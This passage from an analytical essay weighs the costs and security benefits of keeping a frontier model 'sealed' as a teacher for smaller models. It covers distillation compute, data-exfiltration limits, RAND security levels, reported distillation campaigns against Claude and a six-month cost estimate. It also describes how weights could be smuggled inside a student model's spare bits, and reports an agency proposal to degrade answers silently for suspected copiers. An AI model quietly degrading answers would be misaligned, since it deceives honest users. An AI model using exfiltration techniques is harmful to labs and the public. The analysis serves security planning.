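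Customers can also have Opus do most of a job and call Fable when it gets stuck, so they pay for only a few Fable tokens. A sealed model couldn't be sold this way, because it would have to answer live requests from outside.

### The work that Opus couldn't match

Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and office work and sells Fable 5.2 for harder technical jobs. Anthropic's published scores fit that advice.

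| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 |
| Software changes (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 |

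The two Claude models are close on the first two tests, but Fable 5.2 is 16 points ahead in scientific research and completes almost twice as many freelance projects. Fable is also seven weeks newer, so some of its lead may come from better training rather than size.

Anthropic may have a larger model that it doesn't sell. It has mentioned an unreleased research version of Claude, which took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Forlini reports that a team of 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 did the same job in 30 hours, so the model on sale did better on that task at least.

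If Anthropic had sealed Fable 5.2 in November, many customers would have been content with Opus 5.5, but those with scientific work could have gone to OpenAI, whose Astra beats Opus 5.5 by more than nine points on the research test. A lab that seals its best model while its rivals sell theirs can therefore lose some customers' spending on its smaller models too.

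## How much a sealed teacher must still run

The fourth premise is that once a lab decides not to sell a model, sealing it adds little cost. That depends partly on how much the model still has to run. A teacher must write or read a lot of text before a student can learn from it, and every machine running the teacher holds weights that someone could steal. If teaching took as many machines as serving customers, the lab would gain little by sealing the model.

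The estimates here use the larger of the two hypothetical models, which has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. A GB200 rack holds one complete copy. A rack-month is one rack running for 30 days.

### Writing training text

At the rate estimated earlier, about 100 million tokens an hour, one rack would need 10,000 hours to generate a trillion tokens. Fourteen racks could do it in a month, at a cost of about $1.3 million if the lab owns them.

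Some developers have used several trillion tokens of machine-written text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model whose training data drew on more than 8 trillion such tokens. About 6.5 trillion were web text, a trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA adds 2.1 trillion machine-written tokens to an earlier collection. The hypothetical teacher would need 111 racks for a month to write 8 trillion tokens.

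But most of this text consists of rewritten web pages, and small models seem to rewrite them as well as large ones do. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes turn web pages into mathematics problems, then trained new models on a mixture of those problems and ordinary web text. The new models averaged 15.3 on 12 tests when the rewriter had 1 billion parameters, and 14.8 when it had 27 billion. The pattern was much the same across four sizes of new model. However, one elaborate prompt worked better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter, and the researchers tested nothing close to a frontier model.

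A small model needs much less compute. Hugging Face, which ran the project, used 12.7 GPU-years on it, or about 111,000 chip-hours, and generated more than a trillion tokens. The hypothetical teacher would need 720,000 hours on newer and faster chips. NVIDIA also used a small model, with 3 billion active parameters, for its rewriting.

A lab would therefore save its sealed teacher for text that small models can't write, such as solutions to hard problems, and it needs much less of that text. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026), the training text for one specialist reasoning model totaled 40 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote many of the solutions, making at least four attempts at each science problem and 16 at the harder ones, and another model checked the answers.

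The hypothetical teacher could write 40 billion tokens on a single rack in 17 days. If only a quarter of its attempts were good enough to keep, it would need about two months. Long solutions would add more time because their KV caches are larger.

### Scoring a whole corpus

When a student learns by matching the teacher's probabilities, the teacher has to read everything the student trains on. It can do this by prefill, which keeps the chips much busier than decode does. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the work is

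2 × 1.3 trillion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A rack running at 40 percent of its top speed for 4-bit arithmetic does about 7.5 × 10²³ operations in a month. At that rate, the job takes 35 racks for a month and costs about $3.4 million. At 25 percent of top speed, roughly what LMSYS reached when processing input text on H100s, it takes 56 racks.

This is over four times the arithmetic needed to train a student with 100 billion active parameters on the same text, so running the teacher on that text would cost more than training the student. A lab could save money by having the teacher score only the highest-quality part of the corpus.

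Meta avoided much of the computation needed to run a teacher separately by distilling from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. The drawback is that the student must train alongside the teacher, which links their schedules for months.

### Marking a student's attempts

In on-policy distillation, the teacher processes only the text that the student generates. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra shows the scale of a real run, although its teachers were about the same size as the student. Each batch had 1,024 problems, with one attempt of up to 192,000 tokens at each problem.

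Suppose attempts average 30,000 tokens and the run lasts 500 batches (both numbers are invented). The teacher then reads 15 billion tokens, which takes one rack about a day and a half. If every attempt ran to the full length, one rack would still finish in just over 10 days.

The teacher can't score the attempts in advance, because they change as the student learns. The student's writing speed therefore limits how fast training can go. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 192,000 tokens takes 32 minutes, and 500 batches of that length, run one after another, take 11 days. NVIDIA saved time by having some machines write attempts while others scored earlier ones or updated the student. As a result, the student sometimes learned from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

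NVIDIA also found that having the teacher mark the student's attempts worked poorly when the two had been trained on different examples, apparently because the attempts were unlike anything the teacher had been trained on. To remedy this, it briefly trained the student on the teacher's kind of text first. A sealed teacher might therefore have to write some text for each student as well as mark its work.

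A teacher can also judge whole answers, which is useful for tasks like conversation that have no single correct result. NVIDIA built its judge from the full-sized Ultra model because capable models tend to find and exploit the weaknesses of a smaller judge. A lab that used its sealed model as the judge would have to keep it running whenever another model was being trained this way.

### Training the teacher

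Teaching takes much less compute than training the teacher. At Vladimir Nesov's ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, the hypothetical model would train on 156 trillion tokens. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel mentioned a similar figure for a frontier model, 150 trillion, as hearsay. Training would occupy about 1,100 racks for three months if they ran at 40 percent of top speed with 8-bit arithmetic. Using 4-bit arithmetic, as NVIDIA did for most of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, could roughly halve that.

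The teacher then needs reinforcement learning (RL) of its own. Each trillion tokens of attempts takes 14 rack-months to generate and up to 21 more to learn from, so ten trillion would take 140 to 350 rack-months. If labs spend equally on training with text and on RL, as Reiner Pope's heuristic assumes, the teacher's RL would take about 3,300 rack-months.

Labs probably spent less than that in 2025. Patel and AJ wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) that spending on RL was still generally small compared with basic training.

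Reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, doesn't need all its chips in one place. Patel and AJ knew of at least one lab that generated training data on serving machines that would have been idle outside peak hours, so the computing was effectively free. A sealed teacher couldn't use those machines, because they belong to the public service.

Isolation also limits the tasks a teacher can train on. If a task involves live websites, the lab has to build copies of them inside the facility. Isolation may matter less for programming tasks. NVIDIA blocked its model's access to GitHub during RL because the model could otherwise have looked up the correct fix.

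### Compared with a public service

Pope guesses that a leading model handles 50 million tokens per second. At that rate, with the same mix of output, new input and cached input as DeepSeek's service, the hypothetical model would need about 550 racks running continuously. Generating 10.8 million output tokens per second would take about 390 racks, and processing 17 million new input tokens per second would take another 155.

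Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar scale. It spent $2.4 billion on serving in the first half of 2026, enough to rent about 1,900 GB200 racks for those six months or to cover the cost of owning 4,100 for the same period. If one model had accounted for a fifth of that spending, it would have used between 380 and 820 racks.

| Job | Rack-months | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Marking 15 billion tokens of a student's attempts | 0.05 | Throughout the student's run, which may last weeks |
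| Writing 160 billion tokens of hard solutions and keeping a quarter | 2.2 | In bursts, at any time |
| Writing 1 trillion tokens of other text | 14 | In bursts, at any time |
| Scoring a corpus of 10 trillion tokens | 35 | In one burst, or as the student trains |
| The teacher's own RL, 10 trillion tokens | 140 to 350 | Over months, with pauses if necessary |
| The teacher's basic training | 3,300 | Continuously for about three months |
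| Serving the public for six months | 3,300 | Continuously, usually at several sites |

The four teaching jobs add up to about 51 rack-months. They would occupy fewer than nine racks if spread over half a year, which is less than 2 percent of the public fleet. The cluster that trained the teacher could do all the writing and scoring in about a day and a half. Premise 4 is right to that extent, because a sealed teacher needs very few running copies once it has finished its own training.

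The comparison favours sealing less when a model is expensive and has few customers. With a tenth of the traffic, serving the public would take 55 racks, and a busy month of teaching could take almost as many. Sealing would then protect the weights mainly by keeping them at one site with no outside users.

A sealed teacher would still need a large training cluster. A thief could take the weights at the end of training as easily as later, so the lab would have to run the 1,100-rack job in the isolated facility or accept that the model was exposed for months before it was sealed. The table also leaves out use by the lab's own researchers. If thousands of them used the teacher as a programming agent, the lab would need a sizeable internal fleet to run it.

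### What leaves the facility

A lab can send out the teacher's text, its output probabilities or a finished student model. These differ greatly in size, which matters because the draft SL5 standard protects weights partly by limiting how fast data can leave.

Sirovatka and colleagues found that an average token in their 200,000-token vocabulary represents 4.84 bytes of English web text or 3.67 bytes of written reasoning. A full set of probabilities has a number for every token in the vocabulary. At two bytes each, that is 400 kilobytes for every token the teacher reads. A lab could keep only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, which takes about 500 bytes.

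The hypothetical teacher's own weights take up 5 terabytes.

| What leaves | Size | Compared with the teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|
| One score for each of 15 billion tokens | 0.03 TB | 0.6% |
| 40 billion tokens of reasoning | 0.15 TB | 3% |
| A finished student with 1 trillion 4-bit parameters | 0.5 TB | 10% |
| 1 trillion tokens of English | 4.8 TB | 97% |
| The 100 likeliest tokens at 10 trillion positions | 5,000 TB | 1,000 times |
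| All probabilities at 10 trillion positions | 4 million TB | 800,000 times |

A trillion tokens of text take up about as much space as the weights. A limit on outgoing data that allowed that much text out in a month would do little to protect the weights, although compressing the text would allow a tighter limit. Forty billion tokens of solutions are a much smaller problem because they take up only about 4% as much space.

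The teacher's probabilities for a whole corpus are far too large to send out of the facility, so a lab that wants to use them has to train the student inside it.

The top row of the table comes from NVIDIA's version of on-policy distillation, which uses only the probability that the teacher gives to the token the student wrote. Each probability takes only two bytes. But if the student trains outside the facility, the two must stay connected throughout the run, and a sealed facility can't have that connection.

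Training the student inside avoids both problems. For each new product, the lab then needs to let out only one file, which is half a terabyte, or perhaps 2 terabytes if the lab stores the weights at higher precision. It can keep the everyday limit on outgoing data very low, but the facility needs enough extra chips to train the students.

### Copying a model through its answers

Whatever the lab releases carries some of the teacher's ability. A student trained on the teacher's answers gives good answers of its own, and another company can train a model on those. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic called this practice, known as distillation, legitimate when labs use it on their own models, and wrote that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions for customers. It objected to three Chinese labs distilling Claude without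 permission.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in RL, so a model's grades can be worth copying too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

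If answers averaged 2,500 tokens (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would contain 40 billion tokens, as many as NVIDIA used to train its reasoning specialist. That much output costs $2 million at Fable 5's list price. A service that generates 10.8 million tokens per second produces that many in about an hour, so a copying campaign could be hard to notice from its volume alone.

In September 2026, three US security agencies made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also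 said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic also regards the technique as normal, so the two sides disagree mainly about permission and how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

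### Filters and altered answers

Fable 5's filters pass requests that seem to be part of a copying campaign to the weaker Opus 4.8, as they do with requests about hacking. Anthropic says it tells the user when this happens. The company also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless unless tens of thousands of near-copies also come from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

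The US agencies advised developers to subtly change their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reported that developers would do this without telling the user, and that the agencies wanted them to treat a model's outputs as a way the model can leak. An honest customer whom the system wrongly suspects would get worse answers and not know why.

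If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot got useful data out of Fable 5 despite Anthropic's filter, though the filter may have reduced the amount. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three months when the advisory appeared.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 resembles sealing on a small scale, since Anthropic gives the people it suspects a lesser model. A lab with a sealed teacher would give everyone a lesser model, so it wouldn't have to identify copiers to protect the teacher. But it would still need filters to protect the student.

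### Slower and less complete than theft

People who favour sealing can reply that copying a model through its answers is much less harmful than stealing its weights. The White House took a similar view in an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, writing that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026). But it added in the same memo that the copies can perform comparably on select benchmarks and cost less, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

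Copies are likely to be incomplete. A company that buys answers learns only about the subjects it asks about, and usually gets text without the probabilities behind it. It also needs a capable model of its own to train. DeepSeek's Llama student scored far below R1 on Chinese exam questions, even though DeepSeek had unrestricted access to the teacher.

Someone who steals the weights gets every ability the model has, including those nobody thought to ask about, and can also use the model as a teacher.

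The reply is weaker on speed. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, and Moonshot apparently needed no more than three months to make use of Fable 5. A lab that seals its teacher should therefore expect rivals to start copying each student soon after it goes on sale. But they would be learning from a model that had already lost some of the teacher's ability, and they couldn't query the teacher itself.

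## What sealing adds to the bill, and what it protects

A sealed teacher needs few machines to teach, but premise 4 also assumes that isolating those machines is cheap. Withholding a model from sale doesn't isolate it. Its weights may still be on a cluster shared by the whole research staff, or in another company's data centre. In *Security*, a 2025 talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, even laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. Renting space in a data centre also puts outsiders near the machines. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company doesn't need to hack an American lab if it can rent the neighbouring server. No lab that withheld a large model in 2024 or 2025 has said that it isolated the weights.

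### What isolation requires

RAND grades security by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. Supporters of sealing worry about attacks by states, so a sealed teacher would need level 4 or 5.

Even level 3 would change how most labs work. A lab would keep its weights in a few central locations. Most employees couldn't copy the weights and could use them only through a narrow interface, such as a service that accepts text and returns text. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a strict limit on output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings breaks these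 rules because it gives the user full access.

At level 4, hardware caps the data that can leave the protected machines each year at a small share of the weights' size (RAND suggests 5 percent). Changes to the code that touches the weights wait at least a day so that several people can review them. The lab has about 100 security staff, who can veto product decisions. At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connections, behind armed guards, and nobody works there alone. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair a broken machine, even if the system stays down.

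A sealed teacher avoids the hard problem of defending an internet-connected system. RAND believes that nobody can yet do this with off-the-shelf tools against a determined and capable state. For models that serve customers, it wants tamper-proof devices that hold the weights and answer requests but can never release the weights, though it knew of no working example. A model that only teaches could instead use the older method of a closed room and a closed network.

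The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that slow people down. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unjustified. Some thought limits on output were extremely useful and nearly painless, but others thought them useless and likely to badly hurt legitimate work. So there is no agreed estimate of how much productivity a lab would lose.

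### Getting a student out of the building

Limits on output would make it slow to move a student model or written solutions out of a sealed teacher's network. RAND's limit for a level 5 network is 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, moving out the half-terabyte student described earlier would take ten months, and 40 billion tokens of written solutions would take three. RAND's level 4 figure would allow 250 gigabytes a year out of the 5-terabyte teacher's network, so the student would take two years.

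Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if a protected model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. One way they suggest saving bandwidth is to remove the model's reasoning before an answer leaves. That would be fine for most users, but the reasoning is often what a student needs to learn.

The lab would therefore have to make an exception for each new product. Thiergart and colleagues allow large transfers on encrypted physical media, which guards can carry out of the building. An insider might try to smuggle part of the teacher out inside the student's file. RAND notes that models work decently with 4 bits per weight. If the lab releases the student with 16 bits per weight, perhaps half of those bits could carry other data without much harm to the student. In a trillion-parameter student, those bits add up to a terabyte, enough to hide a fifth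 of the teacher. RAND thinks that even a quarter of a sparse model's weights might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Releasing the student at 4 bits per weight would remove most of the hiding space.

### Nobody has built one yet

In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was "currently not possible". SecurityWeek reported at the time that some of the measures needed could take five years. Thiergart and colleagues still aim for 2028 or 2029, and want labs to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. They list several gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the GB200 rack uses, rely on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and commercial security designs for such chips don't cover physical attacks. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

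Other recent work also suggests that the field is still writing its specifications. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists separate talks on the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3, and a government framework for AI data centres. NIST also published its own draft that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), on threats and gaps in protection. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, warns that the methods companies use to monitor office networks may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI cluster.

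In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and elsewhere ranked what the field most needs. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while chips use them came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Several contributors work for a company that sells AI security services. The security vendor OPAQUE has published a standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

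The labs are well short of level 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminals and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

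In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will at least maintain the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can automate AI research, but says it can't commit to that alone. Its own plan for that stage includes research projects on unusually strong security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) postponed the first phase of those projects from May to the end of September and said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one or two years.

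This is a problem for premise 4, because sealing requires isolation, and one of the few companies that could try it doubts that it can be done soon. That doubt may apply less strongly to a model used only to teach smaller ones, which should be easier to isolate than one that researchers use every day.

The only public estimate of the cost is very rough. Nevo wrote that full-scale level 5 data centres would cost "tens of billions" of dollars and that the US government should own them. Nevo would first build small pilot sites that run trained models but don't do their basic training. These sites could house models in an emergency if they turn out to need protection after training. A teacher model would suit such a site well.

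Nevo also argues that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that no company could justify commercially. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) also want Washington to treat lab security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. If governments paid for the buildings and guards, sealing would cost a lab less, but the public would bear that expense.

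### A bill for six months

With isolation included, the cost to a lab is

cost of sealing = revenue lost + idle chips + security + slower work − serving costs avoided

The lab's lost revenue is what customers would have spent on the large model minus what they spend on the derivative instead. Subtracting the serving costs the lab avoids gives the margin it forgoes.

The sum includes the cost of idle chips because the lab can't use chips in a sealed facility to serve customers when the teacher isn't running.

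The cost of slower work is the hardest to estimate. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves that hold the weights, so researchers can't try an idea there until someone has tested and signed the code.

To see which items matter, take a lab with Anthropic's finances in the first half of 2026, when it had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent about 15 percent of that on serving. The other assumptions are invented:

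- The large model would bring in a fifth of the revenue. If the lab seals it, half of that money moves to the derivative and the rest leaves.
- The facility has 1,100 GB200 racks, enough to train the hypothetical teacher, and they stand idle a fifth of the time. The lab could otherwise have rented them out at $288 an hour.
- Guards, shielding and vetting add a quarter to the cost of owning the racks.
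- Isolation wastes 5 percent of the roughly $6 billion that the lab spends on computing for research.

| Billions of dollars over six months | Lab would not have sold the model | Lab would have sold it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | 0 | 1.63 |
| Idle chips | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Security | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Slower work | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Serving costs avoided | 0 | −0.24 |
| Total | 0.74 | 2.13 |

A lab that never meant to sell its model still pays about $740 million, or 4.5 percent of its revenue. That is roughly three quarters of the operating profit Anthropic reported for the second quarter. Premise 4 is therefore doubtful for a lab that wants to protect the model from the start of training, unless isolation wastes much less than guessed here.

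The lab would spend far less if it trained the model on ordinary machines and sealed it afterwards. The sealed facility would then need about nine racks for teaching and perhaps three more for training a student. Renting those twelve racks for six months would cost about $15 million. The facility would need more racks if the lab's staff also used the model for research, but without access to it their work would suffer. Training on ordinary machines also leaves the weights exposed until the model is sealed.

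The second column applies from the day the model would have gone on sale. For Claude Mythos, that day was about fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff started using it, so a lab in a similar position would pay only the smaller bill for the first few months, then the larger one for as long as customers wanted the model. If its next large model also stayed off the market, the loss would continue.

The serving costs avoided are worth less than $240 million to a lab with idle chips and more than that to a lab short of chips. The table also leaves out customers who move all their business to a rival because it sells a better model.

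### A good derivative is also worth stealing

The total depends most on how many customers accept the derivative. If 90 percent of the large model's revenue, rather than half, moved to the derivative, sealing would cost about $1.0 billion over six months. If only 10 percent moved, it would cost $3.2 billion.

But customers accept a derivative because it is nearly as good as the original, and the derivative runs on hundreds of racks in ordinary data centres. If Anthropic had sealed Fable 5 and sold only Opus 5, for example, anyone who stole Opus 5 would have had a model that did about as well as Fable 5 on everyday work.

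If the derivative is much weaker than the sealed teacher, the teacher is well worth stealing and isolation keeps it from the thief, but the lab loses most of the large model's revenue. The cost of sealing rises with the difference in quality it protects, so supporters can't assume a good derivative when they add up the costs and a weak one when they describe the benefits.

One way out of the dilemma is that customers and spies may want different things from a model. Customers mostly pay for ordinary programming and office work, where smaller models come close to larger ones. A foreign government may care more about finding unknown software flaws or speeding up its own AI research. If a derivative keeps the skills that sell and loses the ones a state wants, sealing could be cheap and useful. The replies to the dilemma depend mostly on whether labs can make such a derivative.

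### What the thief of a derivative would miss

Supporters can argue that even a short lead matters. If each derivative matches the teacher of six months earlier, a thief who steals every derivative stays six months behind, while one who steals the teacher catches up at once. The lead would become more valuable if AI began to speed up AI research. If the pace of progress doubled, a scenario included in Anthropic's policy, a six-month lead would be worth as much as a year's lead was before. This argument is weaker because the lab itself decides how long the lead is. The lab earns more by releasing good derivatives quickly, especially while its rivals sell their best models, and each release brings the thief closer to the teacher.

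A lab could also keep dangerous skills out of the derivative, since it chooses what the teacher writes and can omit material on making viruses or breaking into computers. This protects better than Fable 5's filters, because someone who stole the model wouldn't have to run them.

How well a lab can leave a dangerous skill out of a model probably depends on the skill. Few customers need help with dangerous biology, so a lab could omit it and lose little business. Hacking is harder to separate, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has many of the skills an attacker needs. The ability to do AI research may be the hardest to remove, since it consists largely of programming, mathematics and careful reasoning, which many customers pay for. A well-funded thief could also try to train the stolen model in whatever skills it lacks.

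A more convincing reply is that the teacher is the base for the next generation of models. A stolen derivative is a single product that will be out of date within months, whereas a thief who takes the teacher can train it further, use it for research, and distill students of any size from it. The thief also skips the teacher's basic training, which costs about $320 million in computing even for a lab that owns its racks. A derivative's sales are a poor measure of what the teacher is worth for these uses.

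However, sealing the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with the techniques and design choices behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain than a file of weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A state that learned a lab's methods and had enough chips could train its own teacher. To keep those methods from the most capable states, RAND says, a lab might need isolated facilities for its researchers too, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would slow the whole research staff, including the many people who never touch the weights.
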